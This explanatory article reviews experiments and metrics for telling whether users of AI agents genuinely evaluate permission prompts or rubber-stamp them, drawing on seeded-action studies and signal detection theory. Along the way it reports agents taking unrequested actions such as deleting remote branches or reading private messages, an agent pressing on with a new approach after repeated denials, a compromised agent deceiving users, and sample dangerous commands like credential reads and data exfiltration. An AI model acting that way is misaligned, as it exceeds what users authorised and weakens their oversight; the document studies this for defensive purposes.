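# Measuring whether users of AI agents evaluate approval requests or rubber-stamp them: experimental designs and metrics

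## What a checkpoint asks of the user, and why the approval rate cannot show judgement

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, carries out a task using tools that can edit files, run commands, browse the web, send messages or spend money. The model only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes a structured request (a tool call), a surrounding program (the harness) carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. One session can run to hundreds of rounds, and on a personal computer the agent usually has all the access rights of the person who started it.

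A checkpoint is where an agent stops and waits for its user to approve or deny what it proposes. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. They note that a single instruction to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

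At a checkpoint, the user may review a single action, a plan or finished work. A permission prompt covers one action, such as running a command or sending a file. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan, which the user approves or sends back before any editing starts. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, documents a similar mode in *Plan Mode*. For reviewing finished work, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental filesystem that holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them and chosen to keep or discard them.

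Zhong and colleagues reproduce a permission prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called `foo`, one folder above the project. Codex asked for permission to run a chain of shell commands that checks that the file exists, stops with an error if it does not, makes the substitution with `sed -i` (a standard command for editing a file in place), and then searches the file for both words. One option was to approve and tell Codex not to ask about `sed -i` again. The commands are harmless and do what the user wanted, but to know that, the user has to read the whole chain, notice that the path leads out of the project folder, and know roughly what `sed` does.

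### Rubber-stamping and genuine evaluation

A user who works through that script and a user who never reads it leave the same record in a log if both press "yes". Rubber-stamping means approving regardless of what the request contains. Genuine evaluation means deciding based on the request's content, so that the user is more likely to deny a bad request than a good one. Both terms describe a pattern over many requests, so a single click cannot show which pattern it belongs to.

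A user who evaluates requests differs from one who rubber-stamps them in how two probabilities compare: P(deny | bad), the chance that the user denies a bad request, and P(deny | good), the chance that the same user denies a good one. For someone who evaluates, the first is higher than the second. For a pure rubber-stamper the two are equal. Both are zero if he approves everything, and both are about 3% if he denies one prompt in thirty-three out of irritation. A high denial rate is not evidence of evaluation either, since the two probabilities are also equal for someone who denies half of all requests by coin toss. In signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) measures the gap between the two separately from the criterion (c), a person's general reluctance to deny. Evaluation can also be partial. Many users probably deny anything that looks like a deletion and approve everything else, which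 gives them a narrow gap.

Whether a command is bad usually depends on what the user asked for as well as on the text in the approval prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The same command would have been fine if the user had named those remote branches. Practitioners seem to consider the task too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, and 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task.

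To stop a bad action on its merits, a user has to look at the request, understand what it would do, and base the decision on that understanding. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, describes a similar chain, in which oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions have an effect.

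In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents may well have overstated how carefully they read, and the survey did not observe anyone responding to a request.

A user can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving if it shows a command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a common command that compiles Rust programs. If an attacker has tampered with a package the program depends on, the build can read the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and change the user's command-line settings. The prompt shows only the build command, so the user cannot learn this by reading it. The researchers collected 290 public reports of agents misusing filesystem access and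 traced 31 of them in part to prompts that were uninformative in this way.

A reviewer's understanding may also fail to affect the decision. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally in charge but cannot in practice judge independently, for example because they lack time or authority. General knowledge of the dangers does not seem to help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, against 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The association remained after adjusting for how often and how long respondents had used agents, which could affect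 both how many incidents they hear of and how much they approve. This is still a correlation between self-reported answers.

A low P(deny | bad) is a sign that the chain broke somewhere, and it gives no hint as to where.

### Claude Code's approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. Users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. In both posts, Anthropic argues for auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the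 user, so it had some incentive to conclude that users approve by reflex.

The set of prompts changed while the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, so the rise may not reflect growing carelessness. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Actions allowed by these settings never produce prompts, so the approval rate excludes them. Removing routine commands would, if anything, lower the rate, so something else probably outweighed that effect, whether less attentive users, better-behaved models, or a different mix of tasks. Neither post breaks its figure down by user or by type of command, so any of these explanations remains possible.

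The contrast with plans is better evidence. Users who pressed "yes" at every dialogue would reject almost no plans, but Claude Code's users reject about two in five. They are clearly able and willing to say no to the agent, so it is reasonable to suspect that they focus their attention on plans and give little to commands. However, other explanations could also fit these two rates.

One problem with the approval rate is that a "no" can be a request for revision rather than a refusal. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, words the negative answer to a plan as "No, keep planning", which keeps the user in plan mode to tell Claude what to change. Someone who likes nine tenths of a plan and wants the last tenth done differently gives that answer.

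Plans may also need changing more often. xAI recommends its plan mode for ambiguous architecture and unclear requirements, and advises users to skip it for obvious bug fixes and renames. If people use Claude Code's plan mode the same way, plans appear on the tasks where the agent is most likely to have guessed wrong. The survey by Wu and colleagues also supports this explanation. When developers listed their reasons for intervening in an agent's work, 65% chose that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% that its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and only 34% that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The first two are the kinds of problem that a plan can reveal.

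Denials are also an incomplete record of how users restrain an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users moved towards automatic approval but interrupted the agent more often. An interruption can stop a bad course of action without the user pressing "deny". A user can also open a proposed plan in a text editor, rewrite it and then approve it, and the log may record this correction as an approval.

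### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are bad. The base rate, the share of all requests that are bad, is then 2%. Reviewer A reads the requests and denies 15 of the 20 bad ones, along with 15 of the 980 good ones. Reviewer B reads nothing and denies each request with a probability of 3%.

| Reviewer | Bad requests denied (of 20) | Good requests denied (of 980) | Approval rate |
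|---|---|---|---|
| A, who reads | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| B, who denies 3% at random | 0.6 on average | 29.4 on average | 97% on average |
| A reviewer who makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Someone who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A and B have the same approval rate, but A lets 5 bad actions through, while B lets through 19.4 on average and stops none in 54% of runs. The flawless reviewer approves more than either, so a lower approval rate is not a sign of better review. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly warns organisations that audit their human supervisors that a high rate of corrections does not necessarily amount to desirable oversight.

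The reason is a matter of counting unknowns. Write b for the base rate. Then

P(deny) = b × P(deny | bad) + (1 − b) × P(deny | good).

The left-hand side, 3% in this case, comes from the product's log, but the right-hand side has three unknowns. Even if the base rate were known to be 2%, the other two could still offset each other. The denial rate would be 3% if a user denied every bad request and 1.0% of good ones, no bad requests and 3.1% of good ones, or any mixture in between. The approval rate is therefore compatible with any value of P(deny | bad) from zero to one.

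Knowing what share of requests are bad helps us interpret an approval rate only when bad requests outnumber denials. If 10% of requests were bad, a user who approved 97% of all requests could have stopped at most three in ten of the bad ones, which would be strong evidence of poor judgement. Anthropic's remark that most prompts are likely safe doesn't establish whether bad requests outnumber denials, because it is consistent with a base rate of either 10% or 2%.

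The same equation applies to plans. Suppose someone with reviewer A's probabilities of rejection, 75% for bad requests and about 1.5% for good ones, reviews plans of which 51% need some change. She will reject 39% of them. She is exactly as careful with plans as with commands, and her rejection rate is 39% rather than 3% only because plans more often contain something to object to. The 51% is made up, though not an unreasonable figure if "no" mostly means "revise this". The difference between the two rates does rule out reviewer B's habit for both commands and plans, since someone who denies 3% of requests regardless of content cannot reject 39% of plans. It does not show whether people who object to plans also read the commands.

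Researchers could go back through real sessions and label the bad requests afterwards. Anthropic built such a set from its own employees' sessions to test the model that reviews actions in auto mode, and ended up with 52 actions. The company explains that the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture and label it. For measuring human review, a worse problem is that an action entered the set only if an employee denied it or it was flagged later. The set therefore omits bad actions that someone approved and nobody noticed, which are the failures a study of rubber-stamping is meant to find.

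So the researcher has to fix the correct answer before the user decides. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that had set standing rules in advance, 148 of these excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them after the participant had looked at a prompt and approved. In an ordinary log, those 133 approvals would look the same as sensible ones, and only the answer key identifies them as errors. With such a key, a researcher can calculate a detection rate, the share of planted bad actions that users deny, and compare it with the false-denial rate, the share of legitimate actions that they deny. The planted actions are called seeded actions when the researcher also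 makes sure that they cannot take effect, as in the study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers.

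## Planting bad actions among the requests

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether programmers read the commands that a coding agent asks to run. She pays them to fix a date bug in a small online shop's code, with an agent doing most of the typing. This cover task gives participants a reason to want the agent to carry on, as people do when they approve requests quickly at work. If participants only had to judge requests, they would lose little by reading each one, and the study would measure how well they can review rather than how well they usually do.

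Most of the agent's requests are ordinary, such as listing files, running tests or installing a package. The number of ordinary requests sets the base rate of bad ones, which shapes what participants expect. A participant who sees one bad command after thirty harmless ones is in roughly the same position as a real user. If every second request is bad, participants will soon guess what the study is about.

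The seeded action appears somewhere in the stream of requests, and might be a command that uploads the shop's database passwords to an outside address. Participants need a way to find out why they should deny it, and the request alone may not tell them enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, a file it built from raw invoice rows. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, and the request is wrong only because of the file's history. If the prompt leaves out that history, approving the request isn't evidence of carelessness.

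A seed also needs a legitimate counterpart that resembles it. In the online shop, this could be a command that uploads a test report to the shop's own server. A participant who denies both is probably refusing all uploads, but one who denies only the password theft must have checked what was being sent and where. Yan's simulated day had such counterparts in three of its four categories of action. In the spending category, for example, the agent asked to book a $35 airport ride, which the task required, and to add $12 of travel insurance, which it did not. The private data category had no counterpart. Both of its requests, to read bank transactions and private messages, went beyond the task, so a participant who refused all access to private data got both right without thinking about the task.

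The seed should appear at a different random point for each participant. If it always came thirtieth, the researcher could not tell whether people missed it because it was hard to spot or because they had stopped paying attention by then. Yan used two fixed orders, which kept the excessive actions from bunching at the end. However, in both orders the last of the 18 requests was the one to read private messages, so its result mixes the effect of the request with that of its position.

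Participants should not know that their approvals are being measured, so researchers usually give them a true but incomplete description of the study. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw an agent that operated websites for them. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about dark patterns, interface tricks that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

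Approving a planted action must not cause harm. Researchers can script everything, as Yan did, so that the agent has no real accounts to touch. They can also play a recording. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants could pause a video of the agent at work, and the pause stood in for the agent's own requests for confirmation. A third option is to let a real agent run and change only what the approval prompt displays.

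With a live agent, the researcher also has to plan for what happens after a denial. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals an agent had continued with a different approach, and that it was impossible to tell whether it still respected the boundary. If this happened in an experiment, a participant who had already denied the planted action would see a second version of it, so the researcher needs to decide in advance which answer counts.

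The log must also record whether each participant was shown the planted action. *SusBench* (2025) planted dark patterns in websites and found that some participants never encountered them, for instance because they added a product to the basket straight from the search results and skipped the page with the dark pattern. Counting these participants as having resisted would overstate resistance. The same problem arises with approval requests when a user's settings let the planted action run without a prompt.

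At the end of the study, the researcher debriefs participants, telling them what she planted, that it never ran, and why she didn't tell them earlier. She owes them this explanation because she misled them. The debriefing is also her last chance to ask whether they noticed the planted request, whether they suspected a test, and whether they agree that the request should have been denied.

### One dangerous command per session

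Anthropic used a version of this design that planted one bad action per session. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, which may have made the stakes seem low. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

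Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) denied the command. The classifier that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers denied only 6 that it allowed, so both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. The testers' judgement added very little to the classifier's, since blocking everything that either objected to would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

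Each session contained only one planted command, so no tester had become suspicious from seeing an earlier one. Many testers gave one answer each, which keeps the sampling error on the 13.6% to about two percentage points either way. But the study cannot classify individual testers from a single answer.

A more serious limitation is that the post does not report how often the testers denied ordinary prompts. If they denied 3% of them, as users of the product do, a detection rate of 13.6% would mean that at least some testers were responding to the content of the command. If they denied 13%, the same detection rate would indicate almost pure rubber-stamping. The post also does not report how often the classifier blocked ordinary commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

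The post does not list the commands either. They probably varied, since the classifier stopped some and let others through, but readers cannot tell whether they looked like `rm -rf /`, an attempt to erase everything on the machine, or like something a developer would have to think about. It is also unclear how well the substituted command fitted what the agent was doing. The testers' expertise is a little uncertain too, because they are "paid professional testers" in the text of the post but "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's chart.

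Anthropic published the result in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. The company had commercial reasons to want this change. It says auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption, and that at business customers that have adopted it, the people using it deliver about 25% more code changes. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps.

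The classifier almost certainly stopped more of these commands than the testers did, because the gap is 75 percentage points. It is much less certain that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in general, because that figure depends on a set of commands that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Seven excessive actions in a simulated day

Yan's study, run in August 2026 with US residents, describes the individual requests more fully. Yan registered the outcomes, exclusions and types of analysis beforehand. Of the 121 people who completed the study, 113 remained after exclusions. They followed an assistant through a morning of email and calendar tasks, an afternoon trip to the airport, and an evening wrapping up the travel plans. The day included the 7 excessive actions and 11 that the stated goals required. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or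 data involved.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones (a false-denial rate of 5.9%), so they were not rubber-stamping. However, Yan's participants had no cover task to return to. They were told that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and 39% of the requests they saw were excessive.

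In another group, of 44 people, a model allowed 8 of the actions automatically and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 excessive ones. These participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, and most of their prompts were for actions nobody had requested. They still blocked only 53.9% of the excessive actions, a slightly smaller share than the people who reviewed every action.

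The remaining 35 participants, the policy group, wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first, or never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant still prompted them for most decisions. They approved two thirds of the prompts that concerned excessive actions.

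| Excessive action | Approved by people who reviewed every action | Approved by the policy group, when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88.2%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
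| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because people in the policy group saw only the prompts that their own rules let through. Ten of the 35 had set private information to "never", so they received no request to read private messages, though they were probably the most likely to refuse one. Only the 23 who had chosen "ask" received the request, and 17 of them approved it.

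We can remove this selection effect by counting the outcomes for all 35 people. The assistant read the private messages of 19 of them (54%), because 17 approved the action and 2 had a rule that allowed it automatically. That is much closer to the 35% in the group that reviewed every action. Across all seven actions, 60% went ahead in the policy group and 40% in the group that reviewed everything. Selection therefore explains part of the difference between the columns, but a gap of about 20 percentage points remains.

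Yan later extended recruitment for the policy group alone, so the allocation was not fully random. The gap was 25 points among the participants from the original random assignment, only 16 of whom were in the policy group. The study cannot show why people who had written their own rules approved more. Choosing "ask" may have made them feel they had already taken precautions.

### When a user wants what the task did not authorise

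Nearly nine in ten of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant call the airport. The study counted each of these approvals as a mistake because nobody had asked for a call. But many travellers would be glad to have their flight confirmed, and a participant who read the prompt carefully and approved the call because it seemed like a good idea still evaluated the request.

The detection rate has a ground-truth problem because it assumes each planted action has a correct answer, and for many actions that answer depends on what the particular user wants. Yan recognises this and separates whether the task required an action from whether the participant wanted the assistant to do that kind of thing. The detection rate uses only the first standard. Participants had no reason to adopt that standard, since the consent screen told them that there were no right or wrong answers.

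Using each participant's own preferences as the answer key does not solve the problem. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, ask about first, or never do. Participants in the policy group later received 56 prompts for excessive actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Yan's data don't show whether they had stopped paying attention or whether reading bank transactions seemed more reasonable to them once it was part of planning a trip.

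The same questions may also have affected the results. Five of them described an assistant doing something the user "didn't ask" for: buying an add-on or pass, posting a public update, deleting an old record, looking through financial accounts, and reading private messages. These cover six of the seven excessive actions, all but the call to the airport. Participants may have approved that call so often partly because nothing had prompted them to think of calls as something to refuse.

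Technical permissions are no better for deciding which requests users should reject. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent can exceed the scope of its task without exceeding its permissions. Even a command that looks like a security risk may be harmless for a particular user. A browser game about approving an agent's actions included the command `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays the settings file of a common command-line program. The command counted as a threat in the game, and 45.9% of players approved it. Some developers store passwords for online services in that file, but players objected that others keep nothing secret there.

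Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when it graded real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so it used two scales. One measured how severe the harm was, from a reversible change in a local folder to the leak of a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that harm the user had directly requested could be set aside. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions, so these figures depend on how it classified users' requests.

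The two scales also help in choosing seeds. A participant is unlikely to want an action that is both harmful and unrequested, such as sending the shop's passwords to a stranger. The airport call is unrequested but hardly harmful, so approving it is weak evidence about attention. A researcher who needs subtler seeds can write the prohibition into the task, as in the auditor example, where the user has said that only summary totals may go out. She can also drop requests that independent judges rate differently.

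Researchers can also ask participants afterwards. Yan's last screen listed the actions that had gone ahead and let participants mark each one as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". "Not what I wanted" is good evidence that the approval was an error. "Fine with it" is weaker evidence that the approval was correct, because people may defend a choice they made without thinking.

### Why detection rates differ so much

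The 34 people who reviewed every action in Yan's study denied 11.8% of the airport calls and 79.4% of the public posts. If all seven excessive actions had been denied as rarely as the airport call, the same people using the same interface would have had a detection rate close to Anthropic's. Leaving out only the airport call would have raised the rate from 59.6% to 67.6%. The choice of planted actions can therefore affect the detection rate more than the participants' attentiveness does.

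Seeds differ partly in how much knowledge it takes to see that something is wrong. Alex Wauters's browser game has the most data on this. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* (scalex.dev) presents the game as a one-minute test of telling dangerous commands from harmless ones under time pressure, so players know what to look for. By August 2026, the game had recorded over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34% of the commands were threats.

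The headline result, a mean accuracy of 66.3%, is hard to interpret. The report takes it to mean that the average player missed one threat in three. But if it is the share of all decisions that were correct, a player would score about the same by approving every command, since about 66% of them were safe.

Miss rates varied by type of threat. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands such as `rm -rf /`, 23.8% of commands that made lasting changes, such as adding a hidden scheduled job, and 33.4% of those that sent data to unknown addresses or ran untrusted code. They most often missed commands that read files outside the task, such as stored login credentials (35.0%). A command that deletes everything looks dangerous to anyone with a little experience, but `cat ~/.aws/credentials` only displays a file, so a player has to know what the file contains to recognize the threat.

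Results for the game's safe commands suggest that some of this success came from recognising a pattern. Players denied `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. Many were probably reacting to `rm -rf` rather than to what the command would delete. Without this safe command in the game, the low miss rate for destructive commands would have made players' judgement look better than it was. Similarly, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while denying no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

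Detection also depends on whether the evidence is visible in the prompt. The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside address. The script was on screen in the agent's history, just above the prompt, but not in the prompt itself. Players missed three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent out data or ran untrusted code.

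Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of visibility by changing what the prompt displayed while drawing on the same set of scenarios. Participants approved 55.0% of the bad requests when they saw only a short description of the action, and 24.2% when the prompt also included the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect of the steps. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, so the fuller prompt made people somewhat more cautious in general, but it mostly changed how they treated bad requests. People reviewing finished work show a similar pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that programmers often missed silent defects in an agent's code but readily identified those that caused a visible failure.

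How plausible an action seems as part of the task also matters. In Yan's study, the call to the airport and the public post were equally easy to understand, and nobody had requested either. But the call looks like part of getting someone onto a plane, while the post serves no purpose in the plan and tells strangers that the user is away from home. An agent's real mistakes will often be more like the call, because the agent makes them while trying to do what the user wanted. A crude attack may stand out more, but a skilful attacker would try to make the bad action look routine.

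| Study | Share of requests that were bad | What reviewers knew | Bad requests denied | Legitimate requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | That someone was evaluating them, but not on what | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, review of every action | 39% | That their job was to allow or deny actions | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, least informative prompt | 50% | That their job was to approve or deny actions | 45.0% | 8.3% |
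| Hossain and colleagues, most informative prompt | 50% | The same | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | That some commands were dangerous | 65% to 88%, by type of threat | No overall figure |

The results in this table can't be ranked, because the seeds, tasks and participants' expectations differ in every row except the two from Hossain and colleagues. They therefore don't show that people without software experience review agents four times as well as paid testers. Someone who knows that a third of the commands are dangerous has much more reason to read each one than a tester who has seen only routine requests. The same limit applies to the still lower figure in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed anything when a compromised agent deceived them.

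Comparisons are more reliable when the seeds stay the same and only one other thing changes, such as the information in the prompt. If researchers publish their seeds with a denial rate for each, others can test whether a different group of users does better on the same requests. Yan published both, so another researcher could show the airport call and the public post to professional developers and compare the denial rate for each.

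## Scoring catches, false refusals and individual differences

A user who denies every request has a detection rate of 100%, even though her answers don't depend on what the assistant proposes. In Yan's simulated day, she would have stopped all seven excessive actions, but also the airport ride that the task required. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same problem in memory research, where a person with no memory can get a perfect score on 25 previously seen faces by answering "yes" to every one.

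The share of correct decisions can mislead too. Suppose Ann and Ben each review 100 bad requests and 100 good ones. Ann denies 84 of the bad ones and 16 of the good ones, so she is right 84% of the time. Ben denies 98 bad ones and 50 good ones, so he is right 74% of the time. According to signal detection theory, they are equally good at telling bad requests from good ones, and Ann scores higher because Ben is much readier to deny.

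### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Bad requests look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so some bad requests look innocent and some good ones look alarming. A plot of how often each level of suspicion occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, one for good requests and one for bad. The reviewer sets a threshold and denies any request that looks more suspicious than that. In the theory's terms, the bad action is the signal and "deny" is the response that reports it. The detection rate, H, is the share of the bad curve above the threshold, and the false-denial rate, F, is the share of the good curve above it.

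Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. A reviewer can raise H without raising F only if the curves move apart, which means that she has become better at telling the two kinds of request from each other. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that separate the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, which is 0 for a rubber-stamper. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold. Ann's d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. Her c is 0, so she favours neither answer. For Ben, z(98%) is about 2 and z(50%) is 0, so his d′ is also about 2, but his c is about −1.

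With these formulas, a higher c means more reluctance to deny. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the sign of c. Treating "approve" as the response also reverses it but leaves d′ unchanged, so it helps to check the convention before comparing studies.

The formulas fail for someone who denies everything, because z(100%) is infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of denials and 1 to the number of requests, separately for bad and good requests. Someone who denies all six bad requests and all six good ones then has H = F = 6.5/7, or 93%. Her d′ is 0 and her c is about −1.5, which correctly indicates that she doesn't distinguish bad requests from good ones and has a strong tendency to deny. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare this remedy with a popular alternative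 and found it less biased, though it always made d′ somewhat too low. Short tests remain a problem with either remedy, because the highest possible d′ depends on the number of requests. After the log-linear correction, a flawless record gives a d′ of 2.9 with six requests of each kind and 5.2 with a hundred.

The theory also assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes when reviewers become more or less willing to deny, even if they are no better or worse at telling bad requests from good ones. The widths may well differ, because bad requests range from `rm -rf /` to an innocent-looking `npm run analyze` and may vary more than good ones. Approvals and denials alone cannot test the assumption. Researchers would have to ask for graded answers, say from "certainly safe" to "certainly dangerous", and calculate H and F at each step of the scale.

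It is useful to separate sensitivity from criterion, partly because they call for different remedies. A user who cannot see the evidence needs a better prompt, while one who sees it but approves anyway to avoid a delay needs a different remedy. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* both apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The latter lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the reasons overseers miss relevant cues.

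An interface can also shift the criterion without changing sensitivity much. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without AI help, depending on what came with the recommendation, so they needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Differences in d′ and overall accuracy were not statistically significant, although with only 20 trials per person the experiment could easily have missed small ones. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different. An agent that argues for its own request in the approval prompt might shift users towards approval in the same way, and an accuracy score could fail to show it.

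### Four ways of showing the same request

Hossain and colleagues report enough detail to calculate both measures for approval prompts. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to review the actions of an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. After two practice trials, each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on bad requests and six on legitimate ones, for a total of 960.

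Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people per kind. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of approving. In the auditor example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. It did not state that this broke the user's rule, so the volunteer still had to work that out.

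The paper reports how many requests people approved, and the rest of this table follows from those counts.

| Prompt | Bad requests denied (H) | Legitimate requests denied (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details added | 68 of 120 (56.7%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Restriction and chronological log added | 81 of 120 (67.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 1.60 | 0.35 |
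| Consequence display | 91 of 120 (75.8%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With fuller prompts, people told bad requests from good ones better and were also readier to deny. If the volunteers with the short description had kept their d′ of 1.26 but lowered their threshold until they denied 14.2% of legitimate requests, they would have denied 57% of the bad ones. The people with the consequence display denied 76%. By this calculation, about 12 points of the 31-point gain came from readiness to deny and about 19 from better discrimination. The same method splits the 22.5-point gain from the short description to the log into about 9 points from readiness and 13 from discrimination, and the 8.3-point gain from the log to the consequence display into about 3 and 6.

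Nearly half of the fall in c from 0.75 to 0.19 occurs because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moves when the curves separate. The fall therefore overstates the importance of readiness to deny.

The 31-point gain is too large to attribute to chance, but its division into two parts is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the rise in d′ from the simplest prompt to the consequence display runs from just below 0 to about 1.1. This interval treats all the decisions as independent, but each person made 12 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

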